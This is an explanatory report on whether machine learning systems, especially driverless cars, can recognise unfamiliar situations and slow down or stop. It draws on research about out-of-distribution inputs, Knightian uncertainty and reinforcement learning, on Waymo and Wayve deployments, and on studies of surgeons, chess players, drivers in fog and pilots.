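# Risk judgement and machine learning: can automated systems recognise when to slow down or stop in unfamiliar situations?

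## What does it mean for a machine to recognise when to slow down or stop?

Risk judgement, sometimes called risk thinking, means noticing that a situation may be dangerous or not understood, and acting differently as a result. People do this when they brake before a bend they cannot see around, or ask a colleague before pressing an unlabelled switch. Researchers in AI safety and safety engineering ask whether machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer, can do the same. The question matters most for systems that act without a person watching every move, such as driverless cars, robots and software agents.

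A driverless car on a freeway in daylight might come upon a row of cones that runs diagonally into the right-hand lane and ends halfway across. Beyond the last cone, a police car is stopped with its lights flashing, partly in the lane and partly on the shoulder. The painted lane lines continue straight ahead. The training data included many cones and police cars, but never in this arrangement. The lane may be closed or about to reopen, or the officer may want all traffic to stop. A careful human driver who could not tell would slow down and look for a signal.

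Scenes like this are a known difficulty. *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) collected images of more than 5,000 work zones in 18 American cities and concluded that "no two work zones are truly alike". Barriers, signs and vehicles vary with the job and the city, cones don't follow the usual lane layout, and temporary rules replace the normal ones. In one sequence, a worker holds up a STOP sign, then turns it to SLOW as a truck passes. A program could correctly identify every object in that scene and still fail to determine whether the car may go. People find work zones hard too, and 954 died in them in the United States in 2021. In November 2026, Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state had imposed the ban after the company's driverless cars repeatedly drove into active work zones.

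### Three steps that can fail separately

To handle the half-closed lane, the car's software must notice that something is unfamiliar, judge whether it matters, and act safely in time.

The software can fail to notice that a scene is strange and process it as an ordinary one. It might classify the cones as roadside clutter and keep the car at full speed without showing any sign of trouble.

A machine can notice something unusual and still misjudge, in either direction, whether to slow down or stop. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) mentions two sights that have confused self-driving cars but that any person would ignore: traffic lights lying in the back of a trailer, and a plastic bag moving across the road. Braking hard for the bag is a false alarm, and on a fast road it can cause a crash. The opposite mistake is to register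 the police car as unusual and carry on anyway.

Whether a machine can stop in time depends partly on speed and distance. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers almost 28 metres every second and needs about 96 metres to stop if it decelerates at 4 metres per second squared. If the software first detects an unusual row of cones from 110 metres away, it has about half a second to decide before the car must brake, so even a correct decision that takes two seconds to compute comes too late.

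The three steps correspond roughly to stages in an autonomous system, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes as a sequence of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Sensors capture the surroundings, perception software turns the signals into objects and concepts, planning software predicts possible futures and picks a course, and low-level controllers carry it out. A warning raised during perception has no effect unless the planner can use it. If each of the three steps succeeded 95 times in 100, independently of the others, all three would succeed together only about 86 times in 100. A good result for spotting unfamiliar inputs is therefore evidence that the system notices them, but little evidence that the car would have stopped.

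"Recognising" here means that something inside the system changes when the situation becomes unfamiliar, and that this change alters the system's behaviour. The machine does not need to be aware of anything. A car that crawls everywhere does not meet this standard, because it drives as slowly on the clear road as it does near the cones. A car that halts at the work zone because of an unrelated computer fault does not meet it either.

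The report first covers what people can do. The later questions then follow these steps, covering how a machine can measure unfamiliarity, why such measures miss things, how the machine should choose between continuing, slowing, asking and stopping, and what makes the chosen behaviour safe.

### Learning from examples

Much of the software that identifies objects for a driverless car comes from supervised learning. Engineers collect images, and people label what each one shows: a pedestrian, a cone, a lorry. The program starts out as a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, set more or less at random. For each image it computes a label, a training procedure compares that label with the correct one, and the procedure then nudges the numbers so that the error shrinks. After a great many rounds the average error over the examples is low. In symbols, training looks for the function *f*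 that minimises

(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where *x*ᵢ is one of *n* images, *y*ᵢ is its correct label, and *L* is a penalty that grows as the answer *f*(*x*ᵢ) gets worse. No term in the formula stands for a situation that the *n* examples leave out.

The training distribution is the range of situations in the examples, together with how often each occurs. Recordings from one sunny city in summer would give a distribution with mostly dry roads, a little rain and no snow. An input from a different range of situations is out-of-distribution (OOD).

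Developers commonly assume that the data a system meets in use will come from the same distribution as the data it learned from. Hodge and colleagues use the usual name for this, the closed-world assumption, and Lehman and colleagues note that the formal theory of supervised learning also makes it. If the assumption holds and there are enough examples, low error in testing is a fair predictor of low error in use. If it fails, test results no longer support that prediction. The system may still do well, because learned systems often cope with inputs somewhat unlike their training examples, but its training doesn't guarantee that it will.

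Rare scenes, which engineers call the long tail, are a problem even inside the training distribution, because training minimises average error. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset of difficult driving scenes from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, an automated search through driving records kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers then rejected most of these, leaving 0.03%. A program that failed on every one of those miles and drove perfectly on all the others would succeed on 99.97% of miles.

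Whether a driving situation counts as rare depends on the dataset. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) describes a dataset whose makers ranked kinds of driving by their frequency in nuScenes, a widely used older dataset, and treated everything beyond the most common 80% as long-tail. Because 88% of the scenarios took place by day, night driving was classed as long-tail, along with overtaking and changing lanes. These are ordinary situations for licensed drivers. A situation's frequency in a dataset measures how much practice a system has had with it, not how dangerous it is.

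Collecting the missing examples helps a lot. Ghosh and colleagues tested two general-purpose object detectors on work-zone objects. The detectors scored 2.9 and 4.2 on average precision, a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects without flagging things that are not there. A standard detector trained on the team's new images reached 30.4, a large gain but still a modest score. Other cities and types of roadwork may also have objects that the new collection lacks. Police cars, for instance, vary in design from place to place.

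### A changed appearance and a new kind of thing

Situations can depart from the training distribution in two main ways. One is covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the right answers stay the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision system that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night, when a pedestrian looks different but should still be labelled a pedestrian. In their notation, the distribution of inputs, p(*x*), changes, while the probability of each label given the input, p(*y*|*x*), does not. Heavier fog than the designers planned for and a worn camera mounting that blurs the picture also cause covariate shift.

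In a semantic shift, the training labels no longer fit the inputs. The simplest case is an object that none of the labels covers, such as a new type of obstacle in front of a warehouse robot. A classifier with a fixed list of labels will mislabel the object unless it has some way to decline. In a second form, the same inputs come to have different correct labels, so p(*y*|*x*) changes while p(*x*) stays the same.

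The half-closed lane is partly an example of this second form. The painted line looks the same as it did yesterday, but it no longer marks where cars may drive. A detector that checked only whether each object looked familiar would find nothing unusual about the line, the cones or the police car.

The distinction affects what slowing down can achieve. At night, the software's categories still apply, and a lower speed gives it more time and a closer view. If an object fits none of the categories, getting closer will not make it classifiable, so the car needs a response that does not depend on identifying it, such as keeping clear of anything solid. Real changes often combine both kinds. For example, a car built for American roads and shipped to Britain meets different weather and vehicles as well as a different road layout.

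### The operational design domain

An automated car is designed to work only under certain conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). The University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, a guide for safety engineers, takes its definition of an ODD from J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving. The definition includes limits on surroundings, geography and time of day, as well as road or traffic features that must be present or absent. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the state's rules for such tests, adds road type and speed range. When a car leaves its ODD, either a person takes over or the system brings it to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state.

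The domain is a specification that people write, and it is easily confused with the training distribution, which is whatever the collected data contain. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with three traffic signs encountered by a car developed for the European market.

A Chinese sign is outside the domain. Nobody promised that the car would read it, and checking the car's position against a map could show that it was on the wrong continent without using the sign.

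A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but only a handful of training images contain it, too few for the model to learn it. The manufacturer's promise covers this sign, but the data do not support that promise. A method that scores how much an input differs from the training data has some chance of raising an alarm here.

The last sign was in the training data, but the model failed to learn it. Engineers choose some settings before training begins, usually the ones that give the best overall score, and a model with that score can still miss a particular sign. This gap is the most awkward of the three because the input resembles the training examples, so a measure of unfamiliarity could rate it as ordinary. Finding the gap requires tests aimed at the model's own mistakes, or a separate component built to predict them.

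The work zone is the same kind of case as the rare European sign. A domain defined as "freeways, daylight, dry weather, up to 65 miles an hour" includes a half-closed lane, and the car still meets every condition as it approaches the cones. Designers could exclude work zones, but then the car would have to recognise a work zone to know that it had left its domain, which is the original difficulty. Narrowing the domain does help when the car can easily sense the boundary, such as the edge of a map area or a time of day. At the highest of the standard levels of automation, a car is meant to drive anywhere, so it can never leave its domain, and any situation missing from the data is one the manufacturer has promised the car can handle.

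### Risk and uncertainty

A car could in principle handle an unclear scene by working out the probability of each outcome and slowing down when the expected harm was too high. But the economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, separated chances that people can measure from those they cannot, which gives a reason to doubt that a car could always do this.

Knight called uncertainty that can be measured "risk" and the kind that can't "uncertainty", now known as Knightian uncertainty. Champagne bottles bursting during production are a risk. No one can say which bottles will burst, but a producer loses a nearly constant proportion of them, so the loss becomes a regular cost that is included in the price. Knight's example of uncertainty was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. He can estimate costs and demand, but there is no set of sufficiently similar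 decisions from which to calculate how often such an estimate is wrong.

Many of a driverless fleet's risks are like Knight's champagne bottles, in that the operator can count punctures or sensor failures per million miles and plan for them. A particular arrangement of cones and a police car is closer to his factory example, because few cases are similar enough to count. The operator could widen the category to all work zones and compute how many ended in a collision, but that average would be little help in working out what this officer wants. Knight accepted that categories can be widened in this way, since he thought that nothing is absolutely unique and that cases range by degrees from the insurable to the nearly unrepeatable. A fleet that records millions of miles can therefore move some situations towards the insurable end.

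Knight also held that acting on an opinion involves two separate judgements. A manufacturer estimates how a venture will turn out and how far to trust that estimate, and his decision depends as much on the second judgement as on the first. Engineers build something similar when they add a runtime monitor, a component that watches a working system and signals when it may no longer be reliable. If driving software computes that the lane is open, the monitor is meant to indicate how far to trust that result in that kind of scene.

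The economist Milton Friedman, whom Lehman and colleagues quote as a representative sceptic, thought Knight's distinction invalid because we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. On his view, the car needs better probabilities, perhaps including one for "something not on the list". Lehman and colleagues answer that even Bayesian methods, which spread probability over a set of hypotheses and revise it as evidence comes in, require someone to define the set beforehand. Adding "something not on the list" makes the set formally complete, but there may be no recorded experience from which to estimate its probability or how bad it would be. If so, the car needs grounds for slowing down that do not depend on knowing that probability.

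## Does machine learning leave out something that human risk judgement has?

People often slow down without calculating a probability, and several writers argue that when people do this, they rely on something machine learning lacks. The arguments concern forecasting from past data, the mathematics researchers use to train decision-making systems, and how those systems perceive. Because the arguments address different subjects, a reply to one does not answer the others.

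### Scenarios in place of forecasts

In *Risk Thinking*, Dembo (2021) criticises risk managers who rely on sophisticated models to predict the future from the past. The 2008 financial crash and the Fukushima nuclear disaster are standard examples of what such models miss. Dembo proposes running scenarios instead, including unlikely ones with devastating results, and acting early to reduce the damage they would do.

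At the half-closed lane, a planner working this way would list several futures. The lane may be open, it may be closed just out of sight, or the officer may be about to wave traffic across. Keeping to 65 miles an hour works out well only if the lane is open. Slowing to 20 adds a few seconds if the lane is open and could prevent a crash in the other cases, so the planner can choose it without an estimate of how likely each future is.

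An imaginative planner can find a possible disaster in any action. If a car slows down, for example, a lorry might run into the back of it. People have to decide which scenarios deserve attention, and they cannot write one for an event that nobody has thought of.

Dembo's argument is weak as one about machines in particular, because bankers and engineers made forecasts from past data long before machine learning, and software can run scenarios too. Dembo founded a company, riskthinking.AI, that develops data and algorithms for pricing climate risk. His argument does count against a system that learns only from past data and doesn't account for anything worse than the data contain.

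### The Markov decision process

Lehman and colleagues mainly criticise reinforcement learning, in which a system, usually called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers commonly state such problems as Markov decision processes. The agent observes a state *s*, picks an action *a*, receives a reward, and moves to a new state *s*′ with probability P(*s*′|*s*, *a*). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. For a driverless car, the state might hold the positions and speeds of everything nearby. The actions would be steering and braking, and the reward might add points for progress and subtract them for a collision.

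Training looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected value of the following sum as large as possible:

*G* = *R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …

Here *R*₁ is the next reward, *R*₂ the one after that, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Like supervised learning, the usual form of this framework assumes that the agent will work in the world it trained in. A network that drives from camera images can take any image as input, including one of the strange work zone. But training covers only a tiny fraction of the possible images, and the sum does not depend on how the agent behaves when it sees the rest.

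The discount factor also limits how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and γ is 0.99. A collision 50 seconds ahead is 500 steps away, so its penalty counts for less than 1% of its full size (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). With γ at 0.999 it would count for about 61%, but a larger γ makes the training signal noisier and can slow learning. Most training also splits experience into separate episodes that each start afresh. If a robot strains its motors to finish slightly sooner, the wear has almost no effect on its reward within one episode, but on a real robot the wear builds up.

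Researchers have relaxed these assumptions in many ways. In one version, the agent sees only part of the state, as a driver does in fog. Another replaces exact probabilities with ranges. In meta-learning, the agent practises on a family of tasks so that it learns to adapt quickly to a new one. Lehman and colleagues reply that somebody still has to write down the ranges or choose the family of tasks, and must therefore foresee how the future will differ from the present. This is a fair description of the mathematics, but it may not describe what trained systems can do.

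### Rare dangers and unforeseen ones

Expected reward is an average, so it hides risk. Lehman and colleagues compare two taxis that both take 40 minutes on average, but the first varies by 5 minutes either way and the second by 20. A passenger who must arrive within 50 minutes would prefer the first, but an agent that maximises average reward rates the two equally.

The same averaging can also make an agent reckless. Suppose that driving through odd scenes at full speed earns 1 extra point but causes a crash once in 2,000 times, which loses 1,000 points. The average result is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so the agent learns to keep its speed. If designers raise the penalty to 10,000 points, the average falls to −4 and the agent learns to slow down. They can also train for the worst case or penalise variation in results, as researchers in safe reinforcement learning do. But no penalty has any effect if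 the odd scene never occurs in training, because the crash never enters the average. Lehman and colleagues' complaint about a "thin" notion of risk is therefore much stronger for dangers missing from the training environment than for dangers that are merely rare there.

They also point out that companies release many copies of one policy. Hundreds of driverless cars might meet the same unusual weather on the same day and all fail in the same way, even though each failure looked isolated in training. Human drivers vary more, so they are less likely to fail all at once. But a company that finds the fault can correct every copy, which nobody can do with human drivers.

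Lehman and colleagues go further and argue that preparing for foreseen dangers can make unforeseen ones worse. An aircraft that carries just enough fuel to reach its destination has a slight advantage on a normal day but very little room for the unexpected. An agent trained hard in a world without surprises would learn to trim such margins, because they would only be a disadvantage there. The researchers see the same pattern in the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007. Lenders had assumed that defaults on high-risk loans could not become highly correlated, and optimised on that assumption.

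These are analogies, and the paper reports no experiment in which training an agent harder on foreseen conditions made it worse in unforeseen ones. Such training could also help. A car that learns to keep a long gap because the vehicle ahead sometimes brakes is also better placed to react if that vehicle drops its load. The effect probably depends largely on whether training reduces or increases the agent's margin for error.

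### Friedman and the unfamiliar mushroom

In another of Lehman and colleagues' examples, an agent learns which mushrooms to eat from the cap size and thickness of known kinds. It then finds a new kind whose measurements resemble those of edible ones. If its network only generalises from past examples, the agent may well eat the mushroom, whereas a sensible forager would leave it alone because it is new and a mistake could be fatal.

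Friedman objected to Knight that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, and the forager's refusal fits that view. If a meal scores 1 point, death scores −1,000 and walking away scores 0, then eating has the better expected score only when the probability that the mushroom is edible exceeds 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. An agent in a Markov decision process could follow that rule, since walking away is another action it can choose. Friedman's objection therefore has force here, because a probabilistic machine can produce the forager's caution.

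A neural network will return a probability for any input, but there is no theoretical reason to expect a sensible one when the input is far from its training data. It might return 99.95% for a mushroom unlike any in that data. Sometimes there is no information from which to estimate a probability. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a caveman who, without the concept of a computer, had no basis for guessing the year in which someone would invent the graphics processor.

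When one mistake is much worse than the other, as with the mushroom, a rough estimate is enough. The forager only needs to know that they can't be 99.9% confident. But an agent that doubted every mushroom this much would starve, so it must still tell the new kind from the familiar ones. Friedman's objection turns the problem of unmeasurable uncertainty into one of noticing unfamiliarity, which engineers can at least work on.

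### Two ways to prepare for an open world

Lehman and colleagues call the dominant approach in machine learning "anticipate-and-train". Developers collect as many varied problems as they can, add others they imagine might arise, train a single policy on all of them, and release it into a changing world. When testers find a failure, developers add it to the collection and train again.

The alternative, "diversify-and-filter", maintains many different solutions and lets unplanned events eliminate those that cannot cope. The paper's main example is biological evolution, which has left many animals with crude but sturdy forms of caution. Toads try to eat small moving things and avoid large ones, and mice fear open spaces. Such rules produce many false alarms, but a needless retreat harms an animal far less than being caught. An animal can also follow these rules without identifying the threat,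 and a car needs the same kind of response when it cannot interpret the cones.

The comparison makes evolution look somewhat more successful than it is. Lehman and colleagues cite zebra mussels as animals that thrived far outside the conditions they evolved in. The mussels travelled from Europe to the American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread rapidly. Species that made similar journeys and died leave no comparable record. Trilobites, another of the paper's examples, flourished for over 200 million years and then went extinct, partly because better-adapted predators had appeared. Evolution also selects through deaths, which would be an unacceptable way to choose between driving systems on public roads.

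Developers could do the filtering in simulation. Lehman and colleagues suggest training many different policies on ordinary conditions and discarding those that fail on unusual test cases. A person or a language model would still have to anticipate some unusual situations to write the test cases. Lehman and colleagues do not regard evolution as the only way forward, and they write that nothing prevents machine learning from adopting more of this approach.

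A mathematical limit on what training can guarantee does not necessarily limit how well a system behaves in practice. People, for example, can drive well even though evolution selected their ancestors for survival and reproduction, not for driving.

Lehman and colleagues concede that language models are useful in many open-ended situations, even though their training rests on closed-world assumptions. They attribute this to very broad data combined with the ability of large networks to generalise. The training text also includes discussions of uncertainty, probably including Knight's own book, so a model may have absorbed something about the problem. The authors leave open how far this helps.

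As evidence that a gap remained, they cited the ARC puzzles, which test skills that have little support in training data, but they acknowledged that language models had failed at them only "until recently". Success at such puzzles suggests that a learned system can become competent at unfamiliar tasks. It does not show that the system is cautious, since a wrong move in a puzzle hurts nobody.

### A car sent to Britain

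In their best-known example, from January 2025, Lehman and colleagues called it "exceedingly ambitious" to let a self-driving system trained only in the United States drive in Britain with no further training, although people regularly manage the switch with some discomfort.

Before its cars drove themselves in London, Waymo tested them on closed courses, and local staff drove them for tens of thousands of miles on the city's roads (Waymo, 2026). Those miles helped its engineers train the software in a simulated London. In April 2026 the cars began to drive themselves with specialists at the wheel. Waymo's product chief, Saswat Panigrahi, told Koopman, in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, that sirens differ slightly in each city and that flashing and solid lights mean different things in different places. Eastern Eye mentions zebra crossings, where drivers and pedestrians typically rely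 on eye contact instead of traffic lights. Waymo planned to start commercial service in September 2026, but by the middle of that month the authorities had not issued a permit, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*.

A different company opened London's first self-driving taxi service on 3 September 2026. *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Uber was using technology from the British firm Wayve, with a person behind the wheel who could steer or brake. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the law requires that person because the cars hold private hire licences, and that nobody had yet used the separate permit route for driverless services. Wayve's London service does not test the example either, because Wayve collects training data in the city.

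Wayve, however, has tested a move from Britain to America. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* describes how the company put its British-trained model on American roads with no American data. Performance lagged at first, but improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American driving and 40-fold after 400 hours more. *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving* (James, 2025) reports that the company gathered all 500 hours in eight weeks, and that the model then performed almost as well as it had in Britain. Both articles rely on Wayve's own figures, and neither explains what was measured to give the 40-fold improvement. When Wayve later took a model trained on British and American data to Germany, the first results were three times better than those from its first American drives.

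Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that one model drove for more than 10,000 hours in 90 cities in 90 days, without retraining and always under supervision. The company had no earlier data for about 13 of the cities (14%). By 2026 the total had passed 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan, according to the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in the company. By then, the model's training data came from more than 70 countries.

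These results support Lehman and colleagues on the narrow example, since a model trained in one country drove noticeably worse in another. They do not support the idea of a fixed barrier, because a modest amount of local data closed most of the gap and a wider range of training data made the next gap smaller. The comparison with people also needs some care, because a visiting driver has some local information too. An American who rents a car at Heathrow already knows that British traffic keeps to the left and has perhaps read about roundabouts.

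Driving tests in new cities don't directly measure a model's risk judgement. The model may drive well in a new city because the city resembles places in its training data. If the supervisor takes over when the model meets something it can't handle, the test doesn't show whether the car would have slowed down on its own. How often the model became more cautious before the supervisor stepped in would be a better measure than the number of cities.

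### Top-down reasoning

In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) argues that machine learning lacks part of human perception. People combine bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from what the senses take in, with top-down reasoning, in which expectations shape what they perceive. Cummings argues that machine learning has only the first. A driver who sees a lane line partly covered by snow uses both, seeing the visible fragments and filling in the rest from experience.

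Cummings ranks driving tasks by how uncertain they are. Keeping between clear lane lines is a skill that soon becomes automatic, and machines do it well. Stopping at a stop sign means choosing the right rule. Recognising a stop sign half hidden by leaves takes knowledge built up over time, and resolving contradictory traffic signs takes expert judgement. The more uncertain the task, the more top-down reasoning it needs, so on this account machines do worst in the situations where mistakes are most likely.

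The usual remedy is more data, such as more pictures of half-hidden signs. Cummings doubts that enough can be collected, because each new sensor and set of conditions needs its own large collection. Wayve's later figures suggest that the amount needed can be smaller than she feared. Its model improved eightfold on a new type of vehicle after 100 hours of driving data from that vehicle. Her broader claim that machine learning "fundamentally" lacks top-down reasoning describes the vision systems of around 2020 better than later models trained on text, images and driving together, which can use context to interpret an unclear object.

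One of her cases also has a simpler explanation, which is that the vehicle could not drive in reverse. A lorry backed slowly towards a driverless shuttle, and the lorry's driver expected the shuttle to back up as well. The shuttle had no rule for this, and the two vehicles collided. Better reasoning might still have led the shuttle to stop further back or sound a warning.

Top-down reasoning can make people less cautious as well as more cautious. When snow covers a lane line, a driver fills in the line from expectation and carries on. This is useful if the guess is right, but if roadworkers have moved the lane, the same habit keeps the driver from noticing. Expectations do sometimes mislead people in this way.

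People become more cautious when what they see conflicts with what they expect. Cummings cites researchers who put four black and white stickers on a stop sign and made a vision program read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit. A person would find an eight-sided red speed limit sign absurd, and so would have a reason to slow down. Similarly, someone who knows that cones direct traffic will find it odd that a row of them stops halfway across the lane, even if every cone looks normal. The strongest version of Cummings's argument is that a system with no expectations about how things fit together cannot detect when they don't. Giving a system such expectations is demanding but not impossible, because engineers can build a second check that compares the label a program gives a sign with the sign's shape and position.

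People still decide some of the hardest cases. Waymo trains its cars to recognise police officers and hand gestures, but Panigrahi told Koopman that a car may also query a remote operator about whether someone waving it through a red light has the authority to do so. The car has to detect that the situation is doubtful so that a person can judge what it means. Such a system has part of what Cummings thought was missing, at least for the kinds of confusion its designers foresaw.

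### Evidence for and against the claim

A fair test has to measure noticing trouble separately from driving well. Testers could freeze a system, then collect scenes that arose afterwards or that outsiders devised without telling the developers. They would show these scenes to both the system and human drivers, and record whether each slowed, asked for help or stopped before any harm occurred. They would also record how often each did so on ordinary roads.

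The claim that machine learning leaves something out would gain support if broadly trained systems carried on unchanged in scenes where most people slow down, and if this gap did not narrow much as the systems and their training data grew. The claim would be weakened if a system that had never trained on anything close to those scenes slowed down in most of them, with few false alarms elsewhere. Good behaviour after engineers have added examples of a scene doesn't support either side, because everyone agrees that adding examples often works.

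Lehman and colleagues also argue that closed-world training itself causes fragility, which could be tested by comparing training methods. If they are right, policies trained longer on foreseen conditions should do worse on unforeseen ones, and diversify-and-filter should beat anticipate-and-train when both have the same computing power. If Cummings is right, machines should fall further behind people as signs go from clear to half hidden to contradictory. To test Dembo's proposal, someone would have to compare plans based on scenarios with plans based on forecasts, using a record of later events. Most of these tests use human performance as the standard, and these writers largely take for granted that people perform well.

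## How well do people recognise when to slow down or stop?

Some of the best evidence that people can recognise when to slow down comes from surgery. An experienced surgeon does much of a standard operation automatically, sometimes while listening to music or chatting with the team. *Slowing down when you should* (2007), a review of research on expertise and attention, proposed that a critical part of expert judgement is knowing when to leave this automatic mode and think hard.

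### Surgeons and chess players

To study how surgeons slow down in practice, Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010), in *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*, interviewed 28 surgeons for an hour each and watched five specialists in liver, pancreas and bile duct surgery for 147 hours across 29 operations. At one extreme, a surgeon stopped the operation, perhaps to look at the scans again or ask a colleague. At the other, which the researchers called fine-tuning, the surgeon carried on while attending to a minor event. In between, according to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions, *Slowing Down in the OR* (2010), surgeons told others to remove distractions, or dropped out of a conversation that continued around them. Slowing down was mainly a change in attention, so their hands did not necessarily move more slowly.

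In a companion paper, *'Slowing down When You Should'* (2010), the same team studied what triggered these moments. Surgeons planned some of them before the operation, because a step is always delicate, such as tying the blood vessels at the top of the thyroid gland, or because a scan had shown something abnormal in that patient. Others were responses to surprises, such as a tumour found stuck to the surrounding tissue. Engineers could reproduce the planned kind with a list of known hazards, much as a map can mark dangerous junctions. The surprises are more like the half-closed lane. In *The process of slowing down in clinical reasoning during ultrasound consultations*, radiologists slowed down mostly at surprises, including scans on which something they expected to see was missing.

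Surgeons also described "drifting", in which they stayed in automatic mode when they should have left it, and made or nearly made errors. They said fatigue and confidence influenced whether they slowed down. *Contextualizing the Use of Heuristics and Biases* (Leung and Moulton, 2010) found in preliminary interviews that time pressure and distractions also encouraged mental short cuts. Ego and overconfidence could lead a surgeon to look for reasons to dismiss a surprise.

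These studies show that the ability exists, but they don't measure how reliable it is. The researchers chose surgeons with a reputation for good judgement, and interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. No one counted the times a surgeon should have slowed down but didn't.

Such a count would be hard to make, because experts disagree about which moments call for concern. St-Martin (2014), in *Exploring a New Methodological Approach for Capturing the 'Slowing Down' Moments*, showed videos of six keyhole gallbladder removals to ten surgeons who had each done more than 250. The surgeons thought aloud as they watched. Some moments worried most of them, but many did not, and St-Martin suggested there may be no "gold standard" of surgical judgement.

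Chess offers better measurements because a computer can score every move. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) compared how 20 grandmasters played in games that allowed about three minutes a move and in blitz games that allowed 7.5 seconds. Even these elite players did worse with less time to think. Their average loss from imperfect moves rose from 0.20 to 0.38 per move, on a scale where 1 is roughly the value of a pawn.

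The researchers then looked at how seven world champions spent their time in title matches, where each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. The champions played the familiar opening quickly, then averaged more than six minutes a move between moves 11 and 20. For most of the game, moves played in under a minute lost less than slower ones, presumably because the champions saved quick moves for simple positions. Quick moves became much worse once a player had five minutes or less before the deadline. The champions could tell which positions needed thought, but played worse when they didn't have time for it. Because the rules and pieces in chess never change, these results are more about recognising difficulty than unfamiliarity.

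### Driving in fog

*Foggy perception slows us down* (Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues, 2012) found that drivers slow down in fog at least partly because fog alters their perception. The slowing is therefore weaker evidence that they recognise when to slow down than it seems.

Earlier experiments had suggested that fog makes people drive too fast, because objects with low contrast appear to move more slowly. Those experiments had reduced contrast equally across the whole scene, as a dirty windscreen does, whereas real fog hides distant things more than near ones. In one experiment, Pretto and colleagues put ten experienced drivers in a simulator with a screen that filled almost their whole field of view. The drivers practised holding 60 kilometres an hour, then tried to maintain it without a speedometer. They averaged 67.9 kilometres an hour in clear conditions and 53.1 in realistic fog.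 In a reversed fog, which hid the nearby road and left the distance clear, they averaged 104.4.

The researchers' explanation is that people judge their speed partly by comparing the centre of their view with the edges. Fog blurs the distant road in the centre but leaves the nearby road at the edges visible. Because the nearby road appears to rush past, the car seems faster than it is and the driver slows down. When the same ten people compared moving scenes, a foggy scene at about 48 kilometres an hour looked as fast as a clear one at 60.

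The drivers slowed because of how they saw the road in fog. They were trying to hold a set speed rather than choose a safe one, and the researchers lined the road with bare grass so that nobody would slow down for fear of hitting a tree or a pedestrian. On a real road, drivers also know that fog can hide a stopped lorry, and the experiment does not rule out that this knowledge slows them further. Still, the result makes slower driving in fog weak evidence of risk judgement.

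The by-product can also make drivers speed up when they can see less and should slow down. In an earlier experiment in the series, another ten drivers averaged 85 kilometres an hour in clear conditions across three target speeds. When the researchers reduced contrast evenly, as a misted windscreen would, the drivers sped up to between 94 and 101 kilometres an hour.

The drivers also slowed down too little for the danger. In the thickest fog, even a white object would almost disappear at 10 metres, yet they still averaged 71 kilometres an hour. Even with instant reactions, a driver braking at 4 metres per second squared would need nearly 50 metres to stop from that speed, and could stop within 10 metres only from about 32 kilometres an hour or less. The drivers were not being reckless, since the simulated road was empty and they had their instructions. But a driver who relied only on the feeling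 of speed would be going far too fast to stop for anything in the fog.

### Carrying on with the plan

Pilots have a well-documented tendency to carry on when they should not. Orasanu, Fischer and Davison (2002), in *Risk Perception*, describe plan continuation errors, in which a crew sticks to its original plan despite signs that conditions have changed. One analysis they cite found such errors in 62% of the bad-weather accidents it covered on private and small commercial flights. Other research they cite found that the closer pilots were to the airport, the more likely they were to fly through a thunderstorm instead of around it. Rhoda, Kocab and Pawlak (2002), in *Aircraft Encounters with Thunderstorms in Enroute vs. Terminal Airspace above Memphis, Tennessee*, called it a "surprising fact" that airliners often flew through storms near their destinations.

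The 62% is a share of accidents, so it does not measure how often pilots carry on. It excludes pilots who turned back in time and those who carried on and landed safely. Investigators also know how each flight ended, which can make the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time.

*General aviation pilot behaviours in the face of adverse weather* (Batt and O'Hare, 2005) avoids part of this problem because it includes pilots who responded well. It covers 491 Australian accident and incident reports about pilots who were flying by sight and met bad weather. Of these pilots, 280 flew into cloud or similar conditions, 60 made a precautionary landing, often in a field, and 151 avoided the weather, for example by turning back or diverting. Uneventful diversions probably often go unreported, so these numbers do not measure how likely a pilot is to choose well either.

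Batt and O'Hare found that 31% of the cases in which pilots avoided the weather occurred in the first fifth of the flight, while 28% of the flights into cloud occurred in the final fifth. An even spread would have put 20% in each fifth. They concluded that turning back becomes harder as the destination gets closer. Forecasts also become less reliable as a flight goes on, which may account for some of the late encounters. Experience did not seem to help. The three groups of pilots had similar flying hours, but the reports recorded hours for only 132 pilots.

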